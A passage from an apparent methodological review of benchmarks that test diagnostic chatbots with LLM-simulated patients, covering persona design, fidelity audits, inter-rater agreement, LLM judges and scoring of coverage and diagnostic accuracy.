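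Others base their personas on records of actual users. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of triage chatbots used in several countries. For a respiratory screening service in India, the personas include people who write in Hindi, in Punjabi, in a mixture of Hindi and English, and in Hindi spelled in Roman letters with some Marathi words. Local experts who run the chatbots compared the personas with samples of earlier conversations and asked for changes until they judged the simulated conversations representative enough. The designers argue that starting from individual conversations instead of general demographics makes the simulations more realistic.

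Records of real users are a better basis for personas than a model's idea of a Punjabi speaker with a cough, but they limit the personas to people who already use the service. They contain almost nothing about people who gave up after the first message, and they leave out people who never tried the chatbot. A test built this way will tend to miss the patients for whom the system works worst.

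## Checking the simulated patient for errors

A simulated patient may stray from its case file and persona even when its prompt includes instructions to follow them. Developers therefore run a fidelity audit after the conversation, comparing the patient's replies with the file and persona. A few also check each reply during the conversation, before it reaches the system under test.

### Ways to look for errors

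The most direct method is to list the facts in each reply and check them against the case file. The patient may have misstated a fact, added one, or left out part of the answer. Johri and colleagues asked the dermatologists who read their conversations whether the patient's answers came from the vignette, whether they were complete, and whether they contained medical terms. The instructions gave "papule" and "plaque" as examples of medical terms, and "bump" and "spot" as examples of non-medical ones.

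The case file can't be used to check details it leaves out. Suppose the woman with the embolism says she was at her desk when the breathlessness began, and later says she was on the stairs. Neither statement conflicts with the ten facts in her file, so a reader has to compare her replies with each other. In VeriSim, Mansouri and colleagues found that simulated patients invented symptoms at a rate of 24.2 percent without the system's checker. The failure rate was 32.5 percent on a stricter test that also counted contradictions and changes in the patient's age, sex or occupation.

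Readers usually check the persona by comparing its description with the transcript. Chen and colleagues had two senior physicians do this for GPAgentBench-2K, the general-practice test, and the physicians judged that the patient's behaviour fitted the persona in 87.5 percent of conversations. For VeriSim, a physician and a nurse who also knew the intended persona rated the match at 4.10 and 4.05 out of 5, with the rambling patients scoring lowest.

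Matching transcripts back to profiles avoids that problem. Shawon and colleagues, who tested a chatbot that recommends antidepressants, gave two readers the conversations and asked them to identify each patient's profile from a list of three kinds of behaviour and five ways of speaking. The readers recognised behaviour much more easily than speech, which is understandable, since a patient who insults the chatbot is hard to confuse with a cooperative one. "I take Prozac every morning" and "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily" are meant to come from patients with different levels of health literacy, but many real people could say either. The method shows that the profiles differ, but not that they are realistic, since exaggeration makes a patient easier to identify.

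Developers can also run the same case several times. Johri and colleagues ran each vignette five times, but the system under test generated new questions in every run, so both the system and the simulated patient contributed to the differences between conversations. To isolate the patient, a developer can replay a fixed list of questions and compare the answers. If the woman says four times that her breathlessness came on suddenly and once that it built up over the day, that fact is unstable, and two systems could receive different versions of it. This check won't catch an error that appears in every run, so developers still need to compare the answers with the file.

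### What the published audits covered

The table lists the main results. The percentages look similar, but they count different things.

| Test | Material checked | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 180 conversations | Dermatologists | 94.25% of answers relevant and complete; medical terms in 7.22% of conversations |
| GPAgentBench-2K | 32 conversations | Two senior physicians | 96.9% of patient turns consistent with the record |
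| DIPSY (psychiatry) | 46 conversations | Three clinical psychologists | Average fidelity 4.72 out of 5 |
| TeleMedBench | Number not given | Three language models | 97.89% to 99.54% of replies factually accurate |
| VeriSim | 300 conversations | A physician and a nurse | 93.3% of conversations free of invented symptoms and similar violations |
| Antidepressant chatbot | 8,210 medical facts | A language model | 96.6% of facts expressed accurately |

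The choice of conversations to check matters as much as their number. The CRAFT-MD audit checked 180 conversations from 45 skin cases, each run with four systems and all with a single most likely diagnosis. The full test covered 12 specialties and included cases with several possible diagnoses. The audit therefore can't show how well the simulated patient described chest pain or a seizure.

Shin and colleagues sampled more widely for DIPSY, taking two conversations for each of 23 disorders. But they left out conversations with two of the five systems under test, because those systems kept repeating questions and the patient's repeated denials might have lowered its ratings. This makes sense for judging the patient under normal conditions, but the benchmark also scores those two systems, and the audit doesn't cover how the patient behaved with them. A simulated patient might also be most likely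 to add something new when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

The scoring rules also tend to favour the simulated patient. Chen and colleagues told their physicians to mark a turn as consistent if it contained no clinical information, so greetings and filler raise the score. In TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues excluded replies that had nothing to compare with the record, which is stricter because those replies can't raise the score. But they also excluded every detail missing from the record, so an invented symptom counts as an error only if the record contradicts it.

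An average can also hide the errors that matter. If the woman with the embolism wrongly says that she takes vitamins, the diagnosis probably won't be affected, but it might be if she denies taking the contraceptive pill. Under the DIPSY scoring guide, a conversation with one or two minor departures from the profile scores 4, and one with a departure that could affect the diagnosis scores 2 at most. The average of 4.72 doesn't show how many conversations scored 2, which is the number a user of the benchmark would most want to know.

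### One error in 20,000?

Johri and colleagues also report that the patient answered accurately 99.995 percent of the time when the vignette covered the question. If that is a share of answers, it means one error in about 20,000. The 180 conversations would need more than 100 questions each to contain that many answers, and the published example has a handful.

If each conversation had ten questions, which is more plausible, the dermatologists would have read 1,800 answers. A single error would have given 99.94 percent accuracy, and no errors would have given 100 percent. Averaging the accuracy of each conversation doesn't explain the figure either, because one wrong answer among the ten in one of the 180 conversations lowers the average by the same amount. The figure may be a misprint, or it may count something smaller than answers. The paper gives no denominator that would show which.

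The dermatologists evidently found very few errors of this kind, but the sample is too small to establish a rate as low as one in 20,000. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* independent items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 1,800 answers, that is one in 600. But answers in the same conversation aren't independent, since they come from one patient with one case, so it is safer to count conversations. If all 180 were free of errors, up to 1.7 percent of conversations could still contain an error, or about 170 of the 10,000 in the full test, even if the skin cases were typical of the rest.

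The figure also excludes questions that the vignette didn't cover, which are where Johri and colleagues considered the patient unreliable.

### How small errors add up

A low error rate per reply can mean a high error rate per conversation. If each reply has a probability *p* of being correct and errors are independent, a conversation of *n* replies contains no errors with probability *p* to the power *n*. With the 96.9 percent from GPAgentBench-2K:

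| Patient replies | Conversations without an error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 15 | 62% |
| 20 | 53% |

Errors probably aren't independent. A confused persona will make more errors than a clear-headed one, and a patient who has invented a fever may mention it again. When errors cluster like this, more conversations have no errors than the table suggests, but those with errors have several each.

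The table also shows a bias against thorough systems. A system that asks 15 questions is more likely to get a false answer than one that stops after five. A developer who looks only at the final diagnosis might then conclude that the extra questions were useless.

All of this assumes that 96.9 percent is a rate per turn. Chen and colleagues describe it that way, but 31 out of 32 also rounds to 96.9 percent, and there were 32 conversations. Their figure for clinical realism, also described as per turn, matches 30 out of 32. If the physicians gave one verdict per conversation, 97 percent of conversations were free of factual errors, compared with about 73 percent if the rate is per turn and the conversations ran to their limit of ten turns. Even if the verdicts were per conversation, one failure in 32 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 16 percent.

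VeriSim's 6.7 percent rate of invented symptoms is similarly ambiguous. Mansouri and colleagues describe the rate as a share of replies in one place, but elsewhere they refer to the share of conversations without any invented symptoms. The problem is small if 6.7 percent of conversations are affected, but if 6.7 percent of replies are, only about a third of 15-reply conversations would be free of invented symptoms. An audit should report the rate for both replies and conversations, with the number of each used to calculate it.

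### Measuring agreement between readers

Readers can disagree about whether a reply is faithful, so most audits use at least two readers and report how well they agree. Raw percent agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because two readers who each marked 3 percent of replies as wrong at random would still agree on 94 percent of all replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

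κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mansouri and colleagues compared VeriSim's automatic checker with human readers on 200 medical claims by simulated patients. The humans labelled 79 claims as invented and the checker labelled 76. They agreed on 187 of the 200, or 93.5 percent. If each had labelled the same number of claims as invented but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about 52.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or 0.86.

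The physician and the nurse who read 300 VeriSim transcripts judged whole conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether the simulated patient had kept to the truth and 0.83 on whether it showed the assigned communication problems. In the antidepressant study, kappa was 0.93 for matching transcripts to behaviours and 0.61 for matching them to ways of speaking.

When errors are rare, kappa depends on a few verdicts. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.98 for factual consistency in GPAgentBench-2K. Their 32 conversations contained at most about 320 patient replies, with so few errors that a single disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.95. The reported figure is therefore hard to reconcile with an audit of individual replies, and even harder to reconcile with an audit of whole conversations.

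Shin and colleagues used a different measure, Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and gives partial credit for near misses. On fidelity, the AC2 between a language model and the psychologists' majority rating was 0.97, although they gave exactly the same score in only 74 percent of conversations. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so most disagreements were by a single point and lowered the AC2 only slightly. The 0.97 shows that the model's scores were rarely far from the psychologists', but it is weaker evidence that the model would notice a bad conversation, since the sample had so few.

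Two readers can also agree because they make the same mistake or apply the same lenient rule. For example, two of the DIPSY psychologists accepted denials of unlisted symptoms.

### Language models as judges

People can't read every conversation in a large test, so researchers often have a language model do it. The model gets the case file, the transcript and the same scoring guide as the human readers. The researchers compare its scores with the humans' on a sample and, if they agree well enough, have it score the rest. In VeriSim, agreement on truthfulness (kappa) was 0.87 between the model and the human readers, close to the 0.91 between the humans themselves. The model then assessed all 2,100 conversations. In DIPSY, the model was checked on 46 conversations and then scored 2,068.

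A judge may be too lenient when the simulated patient runs on the same model. Zhu and colleagues ran their patient on Gemini 3.8 Flash and had three models check its replies for factual errors. GPT-6.1 Sol found errors in 2.1 percent of replies, Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.1 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 0.5 percent. Gemini also gave the patient the highest score of the three judges for completing its agenda. Gemini may have favoured its own patient, or the other models may have flagged correct replies. Zhu and colleagues report no human check that would show which explanation is right. The choice of judge has a large effect on the estimated share of conversations without errors. If errors are again assumed to be independent, the three rates imply that between 73 and 93 percent of conversations with 15 checkable replies contain no factual errors.

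Shin and colleagues used a judge from another company's model family, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't show whether the judge can detect errors.

### Planting errors to test the judge

Shawon and colleagues' simulated patient expressed nearly every fact correctly, so a careless reader who marked everything as accurate would have looked reliable. They therefore altered 292 of the 1,786 facts in 100 conversations, replacing each with a similar but clinically different one, such as prehypertension for hypertension or prediabetes for diabetes. A nurse, a psychology graduate and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the facts as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported by the profile.

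| Facts | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,786 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| The 292 altered facts | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The fall from 0.78 to 0.24 looks like a failure of the judge, but the two people fell almost as far.

Kappa is lower on the altered facts than on the full set mainly because the judge and the people disagreed more often, on about one altered fact in five. A rough reconstruction from the scores that Shawon and colleagues publish for each label puts agreement on the altered facts at about 78 percent, against about 72 percent expected by chance. On the full set, agreement was well over 90 percent. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the items have the same right answer, as the altered facts do ("inaccurate"), because chance agreement is high. But chance agreement was about as high on the full set, where most facts are accurate, so it can't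 be the main reason for the difference.

The alterations were hard to judge. Hypertension described in a patient's everyday words, such as "my blood pressure runs a bit high", sounds much like prehypertension, so one reader may accept the phrase as a loose paraphrase while another marks it as wrong. The overall figure of 0.78 largely reflects the easier task of telling unchanged facts from altered ones.

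By the same reconstruction, the judge and the people each accepted about one altered fact in six, on average. These errors were subtle by design, and an audit would presumably catch a higher share of gross ones. But subtle errors can matter in a diagnostic test. For a doctor who suspects a clot, it matters a lot if the patient says "breathless for a few days" instead of "since yesterday".

The judge was even worse at spotting details that the profile didn't contain. The people found 109 and the judge found 76, and the published agreement score implies that the judge caught only about half of the cases the people found. Most of these details were incidental, such as a headache or a dose of ibuprofen. When the judge later assessed 8,210 facts, it classed 1.1 percent as inaccurate and 2.3 percent as unsupported, though the second figure is probably too low.

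Other developers could easily copy this method. A judge's agreement with people on an ordinary sample mostly shows that both can recognise a correct reply. Testing the judge on twenty planted errors that would change a diagnosis would be more informative than testing it on another hundred clean transcripts.

### Checking replies before they are sent

An audit finds errors after they have affected the score. A checker that reads each reply before it is sent, like VeriSim's, can stop some errors by sending the reply back to be rewritten.

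On the 200 labelled claims, the checker caught 71 of the 79 that were invented. The eight it missed, such as a drug of the same class as one the patient took, resembled something in the record. It also rejected five legitimate claims, all colloquial descriptions of things in the record.

Mansouri and colleagues tracked the claims that the checker rejected. The first rewrite fixed 23 percent, the second fixed 74 percent, and the software replaced the remaining 3 percent with a stock reply that the patient wasn't sure. No rejected claim reached the system under test, because the software is designed to replace any claim that keeps failing. This result doesn't cover invented claims that the checker missed.

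False alarms would be a bigger problem in use than on the benchmark, where 40 percent of the claims were invented. If only 20 in 1,000 claims were invented, the checker would, at the measured rates, catch 18 of them and wrongly reject about 40 of the 980 legitimate claims, so roughly two out of three rejections would be mistakes. Because the mistakes fall on colloquial wording, rewriting the rejected replies could push patients towards the clinical language that developers try to avoid. If the rewrites also fail, the patient says it isn't sure about something it knows, and the system under test doesn't get a fact it properly asked for. Developers should therefore log every rejected reply and its replacement.

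Llama 3.1 both wrote and checked VeriSim's replies, so it might have overlooked its own mistakes. Mansouri and colleagues replaced it with Qwen 2.5 in both roles and got almost the same rate of invented symptoms, 7.1 percent compared with 6.7 percent. This shows that the design doesn't depend on one particular model, but the checker could still have missed the writer's mistakes because both were again the same model. The comparison with human labels is better evidence that the checker works.

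Checking also takes time and costs money. Each reply needs one model call to write it and two to check it, so a reply that goes through both rewrites needs nine. DIPSY avoids much of this by giving the model that writes the reply only one fact, although that model can still invent something.

### How accurate does the patient have to be?

Patient actors also forget details and improvise, so simulated patients shouldn't be expected to be perfect. Trainers can check an actor in much the same way, by marking a recording against the script. But an actor's score on one checklist can't be compared directly with a model's score on another, because scores depend on how finely each checklist divides the facts and whether it counts omissions. A fair comparison would have actors and simulated patients play the same cases, with the same readers marking written transcripts of both.

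The kind of error matters as well as the rate. An actor who has misunderstood the script may make the same mistake with every candidate, which at least treats them all alike. A simulated patient can make different mistakes in different runs, telling one system that the breathlessness was sudden and another that it was gradual. Repeating each case several times averages out some of this variation, but it doesn't help if one system's style of questioning provokes more errors than another's. Developers should therefore calculate the patient's error rate separately for each system they compare.

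A simulated patient can be free of factual errors and still make a poor test. The woman with the embolism revealed very different numbers of facts in answer to the same questions under the loose, strict and staged disclosure rules. Every fact matched her file, so all three versions would get full marks for factual accuracy. An audit has to check disclosure separately, by judging whether the question called for each fact the patient revealed.

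A clean audit does not prove that the file is complete, or that the simulated patient is as hard to interview as a real one.

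## Scoring information gathering and diagnosis

Once a simulated patient has passed its fidelity audit, most developers give the system under test separate scores for how much of the case it uncovered and whether it reached the right diagnosis. They need both because a system with extensive medical knowledge may guess correctly from a few facts, or may take a complete history and still draw the wrong conclusion.

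### Coverage

Coverage measures how much the system found out:

coverage = relevant facts drawn out / relevant facts in the case file

Suppose a system asks the woman with the embolism eight questions. Her answers give six of the ten facts in her file: she has been breathless since yesterday, the breathlessness began suddenly, she has a sharp pain on the right, she has no fever, she has no cough, and she doesn't smoke. The system's coverage is therefore 0.6.

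A more talkative version of the patient might get the same eight questions and add, without being asked, that she was on a long flight last week and takes the pill. The transcript would then contain eight facts, and a grader that counts them all would report 0.8, although the system interviewed her no better. A careful grader therefore keeps two counts. The number of facts given in answer to questions measures the interviewing, and the total measures the information the system had when it made its diagnosis.

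Scorers also need a rule for whether to count the opening complaint. The woman mentions her breathlessness whatever the system does, and excluding that fact lowers the score from 0.60 (6/10) to 0.56 (5/9). Either rule is fine if scorers apply it to every system.

Plain coverage treats childhood asthma and the contraceptive pill as equally worth knowing. A weighted version gives each fact a number for its importance:

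weighted coverage = total weight of the facts drawn out / total weight of all the facts

If the sudden onset, the sharp pain, the flight, the pill and the mother's clot weigh 3 each and the other five facts weigh 1 each, the total is 20. The interview above collected a weight of 10, so it scores 0.5. An interview that found the breathlessness and all five heavy facts would also have six of the ten facts, but its weighted coverage would be 16/20, or 0.8. Weighting also makes a talkative patient more of a problem, because if the patient volunteers the flight and the pill, the first interview's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

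Results from Gong and colleagues suggest that plain coverage is a poor guide to whether a system found the useful facts. GPT-5 made all the diagnoses, using interviews conducted by different systems. It was right in 66.2 percent of cases with interviews by Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest coverage (0.385), and in 68.4 percent with interviews by GPT-5-Chat, which had a coverage of only 0.302. Interviews by GPT-4o, which had a coverage of 0.374, closed almost two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between diagnosing from the main complaint alone and diagnosing from the complete file.

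Someone who knows the diagnosis has to choose the weights, which can make useful questions look unimportant. The absence of fever seems to matter little in a case of embolism, but a doctor who is still considering pneumonia needs to ask about fever. In DIPSY, a psychiatric test by Shin and colleagues, the value of a question depends instead on the candidate diagnoses, which the system lists at every turn. A question earns credit if it helps to tell those candidates apart or checks something that one of them requires, and earns nothing if the patient has already answered it. Two psychiatrists rated 351 questions, and their ratings correlated moderately with this score (0.46). However, a system with the wrong candidates can still earn full credit for questions that tell them apart.

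### Facts per question

Systems can raise their coverage simply by asking more, so testers also measure efficiency:

facts per question = facts drawn out / questions asked

An AI that learns six facts from eight questions scores 0.75 facts per question. The tester has to count questions rather than messages, because a single message such as "Any fever, cough or leg pain?" contains three questions. Zhu and colleagues count these "question points" in TeleMedBench, their test of online consultations.

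This measure penalises some good questions. Asking about the woman's legs, for example, produces no fact from her file. A fairer measure would be how much the answer is likely to reduce the doctor's uncertainty. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity, called expected information gain, to choose questions. In its system, a language model only talks to the patient, while a separate statistical module keeps a probability for each disease and decides what to ask.

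The invented figures for leg swelling from the section on unscripted questions show how the calculation works. Before the question, the probability of an embolism is 50 percent, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Four patients in ten say yes, which raises the probability to 75 percent and leaves 0.81 bits. Six in ten say no, which lowers it to 33 percent and leaves 0.92 bits. The average uncertainty after the question is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.88 bits. The question therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.12 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a scan that showed for certain whether the patient had an embolism.

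To score a test this way, a developer needs to know how often patients with each disease give each answer. Kesmen and colleagues took these figures from about a million synthetic patient records or had a language model estimate them, but few test designers have such records or estimates.

### Accuracy and when to stop

Diagnostic accuracy looks simple:

diagnostic accuracy = correct diagnoses / cases

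But systems don't always give a diagnosis, and it matters whether the cases without one stay in the denominator. In GPAgentBench-2K, the general-practice test by Chen and colleagues, the system can refer a patient to a specialist instead of diagnosing. The model Kimi K2.6 referred 71.8 percent of the patients it should have managed itself, and a referral ends the case. It also referred most of the patients who did need a specialist, so it diagnosed only about a third of all patients. Its published accuracy is nevertheless 56.7 percent, which is possible only as a share of the diagnoses it made. A system can raise a score of this kind by passing on the difficult patients. Publishing the share of patients diagnosed next to the accuracy makes that visible. (Kesmen and colleagues do so, but they call this share "coverage".)

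An interviewing model also has to decide when it has enough information to stop asking questions. DeepSeek-V3 stopped after about five of the ten questions that Gong and colleagues allowed. Its interviews led to the right diagnosis in 55.5 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for Qwen3-8B, a model nearly 80 times smaller that used almost all ten.

Shin and colleagues check whether a system had enough evidence for its diagnosis by calculating what share of the official criteria for that disorder the interview had settled. The five systems they tested averaged between 0.58 and 0.73. Because the measure applies to wrong diagnoses too, it can separate a failure to gather evidence from a failure to interpret it. Llama 3.3 70B gathered sufficient evidence for its diagnosis but was still wrong in 30 percent of interviews, and Qwen3 235B did so in 19 percent. More questions of the same kind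 would not have helped in these interviews, since the systems had collected support for the wrong disorder.

This method needs written criteria, and pulmonary embolism has none. A tester could instead give the transcript so far to a fixed diagnosing model after every answer, and note the point from which the model consistently names the right disease. If that happens after the woman's sixth answer and the system stops after the eighth, the last two questions were unnecessary. If the system stops after the fourth, the tester has to make it continue to find out how many more questions it needed. The result depends on the diagnosing model, and if that model never gets the diagnosis right, there is no such point to measure from.

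### How graders match diagnoses

The answer key for the woman reads "pulmonary embolism", but a system might write "a blood clot in the lung". A program that compares text would mark the second answer wrong, so most tests, including CRAFT-MD, use a language model as the grader.

Graders are more likely to make mistakes when one name is broader than the other than when the two are synonyms. Chen and colleagues tell their grader to accept "bacterial pneumonia" for "pneumonia", because the core condition is the same, and to reject "infection" for "urinary tract infection" as too vague. "Venous thromboembolism" for "pulmonary embolism" falls between these examples, because it includes clots in the leg as well as the lung, but a doctor who wrote it would order the right scan. The grader receives only the names, so it can't take into account what the answer evidently meant.

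Benchmarks also differ in how they score cautious answers. A sensible doctor might say that the woman probably has an embolism but could have a collapsed lung. CRAFT-MD scores that answer zero because it contains two diagnoses. TeleMedBench accepts reasonable alternatives and appropriate uncertainty, so its pass rates are not comparable with accuracy on a test that requires a single diagnosis.

Johri and colleagues report that CRAFT-MD's grader agreed with experts 93.35 percent of the time. The remaining 6.65 percent matters most when few diagnoses are correct. For example, GPT-4 scored 26.4 percent in conversations without answer options. Assuming the same rate of disagreement throughout the test, experts would have scored it at about 20 percent if the grader's only mistakes were accepting wrong diagnoses, or about 33 percent if its only mistakes were rejecting correct ones. These mistakes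 affect comparisons between systems less, provided the grader makes the same ones with every system, but it could wrongly reject more diagnoses from a system that words them unusually.

The newer grader in GPAgentBench-2K, which runs on GPT-5.4, did better. Two senior physicians scored 200 diagnoses from 16 systems using the same rules as the grader, and the average agreement (kappa) between the grader and the physicians was 0.92.

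### Where GPT-4 lost its accuracy

CRAFT-MD's main experiment, on models from 2023, is still the clearest attempt to find out why an interview lowers accuracy. With four answer options, GPT-4's accuracy was 0.820 from the full vignette, 0.627 after an interview, and 0.669 from a one-paragraph summary of the interview.

The summary contains only what came up in the interview, but in the compact form of a vignette. The difference between 0.820 and 0.669, or 0.151, should therefore reflect information missing from the conversation. The difference between 0.669 and 0.627, or 0.042, should reflect the difficulty of using information scattered across many turns. Together they make up the whole loss of 0.193. This split is an inference from the published figures, which allow the same calculation for the other models:

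| Model and format | Full vignette | Conversation | Summary | Loss from missing information | Loss from scattered information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four options | 0.820 | 0.627 | 0.669 | 0.151 | 0.042 |
| GPT-3.5, four options | 0.657 | 0.467 | 0.507 | 0.150 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-v2-7b, four options | 0.637 | 0.426 | 0.513 | 0.124 | 0.087 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, four options | 0.395 | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
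| GPT-4, no options | 0.486 | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.008 |
| GPT-3.5, no options | 0.375 | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.201 | 0.005 |

Missing information accounts for most of the loss in every row, and for nearly all of it when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no options to choose from. Mistral had the most trouble with scattered information. With four options, it scored slightly higher with only the patient's first message (0.448) than after a full interview (0.426).

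"Missing information" is a broad label, though. The vignettes use precise clinical terms and the patient uses lay language, so some of the loss may come from vaguer wording. The summaries could also record things that never came up as things the patient denied. The interviewer was not always at fault for missing facts. GPT-4's instructions were to ask about symptoms, history and medications, but they didn't mention examination findings, which many vignettes contain. In the rash case, a system that followed its instructions exactly would not have learned that the blisters broke under firm pressure.

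### How current systems score

Newer systems seem to lose less accuracy when they have to question the patient. Chen and colleagues first gave the systems they tested all the evidence, then withheld more and more of it so that the systems had to obtain it themselves. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points when the systems had to question the patient, and by another 7.0 when they also had to choose which tests to order. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 lost 19 points when it had to question the patient, or 22 without answer options. The comparison is loose because the systems in the newer test apparently still had the examination findings and test results when they began to ask questions, which makes a good history less important.

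With all the evidence withheld, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at 70.0 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 66.8 and GPT-5.4 at 64.1. Claude Opus 4.7 also used the fewest turns, averaging 5.6 of its ten. But it kept 67.2 percent of the patients who needed a specialist instead of referring them, compared with 51.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 47.8 percent for Gemini. This is the most dangerous failure in the test, and a diagnosis score alone would not show it.

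The newest systems appear in TeleMedBench. The table gives a selection, with each company's setting for reasoning effort in brackets:

| System | Questions per consultation | Diagnosis passed | All clinical decisions passed | Free of misleading or harmful medical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon (high) | 19.3 | 80% | 38.1% | 96% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 (max) | 17.2 | 77% | 33.5% | 98% |
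| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (high) | 26.7 | 72% | 43.1% | 46% |
| GPT-6-Astra (high) | 13.5 | 67% | 30.2% | 100% |
| GPT-6-Luna (high) | 8.5 | 39% | 14.7% | 100% |

Most systems now do better on diagnosis than on medication, where even the best passed only about half the time. To pass on all clinical decisions, a system also had to get tests, procedures, referral and follow-up right.

Systems that asked more questions tended to make better decisions. Grok-4.3 and GPT-6-Luna asked the fewest and had the lowest pass rates for diagnosis, but they may simply be weaker models, so asking more might not have helped them. MiniMax asked the most and scored highest on clinical decisions, but more than half its consultations contained a medical statement that the graders judged moderately misleading or potentially harmful. It also wrote the longest replies, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

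TeleMedBench doesn't measure coverage, so a failed diagnosis there could come from a missing fact or from poor reasoning. DIPSY shows more clearly how current systems gather evidence. At each turn, Shin and colleagues compared the system's list of candidate disorders with those that still fitted everything the patient had said. Most systems' lists were more often too short than too long, meaning they dropped plausible disorders before they had the evidence to exclude them. GPT 5.4 kept the widest list and collected the most evidence for its diagnoses, but it needed 15 turns, compared with 7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B used nearly all of its 20 turns and asked the least useful questions.

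The low coverage that Gong and colleagues found in models from 2025 is less poor than it looks, because the systems had only ten rounds and the average case has about 24 facts. The best score, 0.385, corresponds to about nine facts. An interviewer who learned exactly one fact from every question would have scored only about 0.42. Gong and colleagues take 0.385 as evidence that these systems rely on at most 40 percent of the available information, but it is unclear whether the score is a literal share. They define coverage as a proportion, but they also write that a model judge rated every measure except diagnosis and efficiency from 1 to 5, and that they rescaled the ratings.

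### When the patient model changes the score

All these scores depend on the test as well as on the system. Shin and colleagues ran every system twice, once with GPT 5.6 Terra as both patient and judge and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles:

| System | Accuracy with GPT 5.6 Terra | Accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Turns with GPT 5.6 Terra | Turns with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 77.4% | 8.4 | 6.9 |
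| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 69.6% | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 73.6% | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 50.9% | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 45.8% | 19.4 | 18.9 |

Four systems did better when a Gemini model played the patient than when a GPT model did, and only GPT 5.4 did worse. As a result, GPT 5.4 beat Gemini 3.8 Flash with the GPT patient but lost to it with the Gemini patient.

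The table doesn't establish that models do best with patients from their own family, though the results fit that idea. A four-point drop could be chance with 345 patients, and Qwen and Llama gained more from the Gemini patient than Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The two patients also behaved differently. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the Gemini patient as more realistic in conversation (4.89 against 4.67 out of 5) and the GPT patient as more faithful to its profile (4.89 against 4.73). GPT 5.4 asked the Gemini patient far fewer questions than the GPT patient, so it may have stopped too early.

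A simulated patient's instructions can matter as much as the model that plays it. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with a basic patient and then added restrictions one at a time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage fell from 0.513 with the basic patient to 0.438 when the patient could reveal at most three facts per reply, and to 0.397 when the patient also spoke vaguely. Adding memory lapses and emotional replies left it at 0.395. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 57.6 to 51.4 percent over the same steps. The limit on disclosure caused most of the loss in coverage but barely affected accuracy, which fell mainly when the patient spoke vaguely.

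### One model in several roles

In that experiment, GPT-4o-mini conducted the interview, made the diagnosis, played the patient and judged the conversation. Even with the most difficult patient, its coverage of 0.395 was higher than that of any system in the main comparison, including much larger models. GPT-4o-mini may be good at asking questions. But it may also phrase questions in a way that another copy of itself can easily match to the case file, and a judge built on the same model may then be lenient in counting the information gathered. Gong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a different patient or judge, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

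GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the systems under test, so Chen and colleagues checked for favouritism by having Claude Opus 4.7 regrade three leading systems. No diagnosis score changed by more than 0.6 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The GPT grader ranked GPT-5.4 last of the three, and the Claude grader scored Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower than the GPT grader had. This is good evidence that using the same model as grader and test subject is fairly safe when the grader has clear rules for matching diagnosis names. The check didn't cover the simulated patient, which was always played by GPT-4o-mini.

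Shin and colleagues changed the patient model and the judge at the same time. To separate the effects of each, a developer would have to run the same cases with every combination of the two. Changing only the judge takes little extra work because the new judge can score existing transcripts, whereas a new patient model requires new conversations.

### Too few repeats

Chance affects scores in several ways. The cases are a sample, and for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases the standard error is:

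standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 50 cases and an accuracy of 60 percent, the standard error is 7 points, so two systems can easily differ by 10 points by chance. With 500 cases it is about 2 points. Running each case several times doesn't remove this error, because it adds no new cases. Johri and colleagues based their error bars on all 10,000 conversations, although these came from 2,000 vignettes, so the true uncertainty may be up to about twice as large. A loss of 19 points is too large for this to matter, but it could matter for the small differences between conversations and summaries.

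The system and the patient also behave differently each time, and the grader may give the same transcript a different verdict. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects. When they graded the same transcripts three times, 90 to 94 percent of consultations got the same overall verdict every time, and the standard deviation of the overall pass rates was below one point. When they repeated the consultations, the standard deviation reached 1.8 points.

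The variation between runs is small, but it can change the order at the top of a ranking. In the main text-only results, GPT-6-Astra passed 22.4 percent of consultations overall in a single run, ahead of Claude-Opus-5.5, which averaged 21.1 percent over three. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-6-Astra three more times, it also averaged 21.1 percent.

### Two simulators, one system

Kesmen and colleagues tested six ordinary language models and six versions of MoBayes with different models handling the conversation. They used two published patient simulators, which played cases from the same synthetic collection. One was PatientSim, set to a cooperative persona, and the other came from MEDDxAgent, an earlier diagnostic system.

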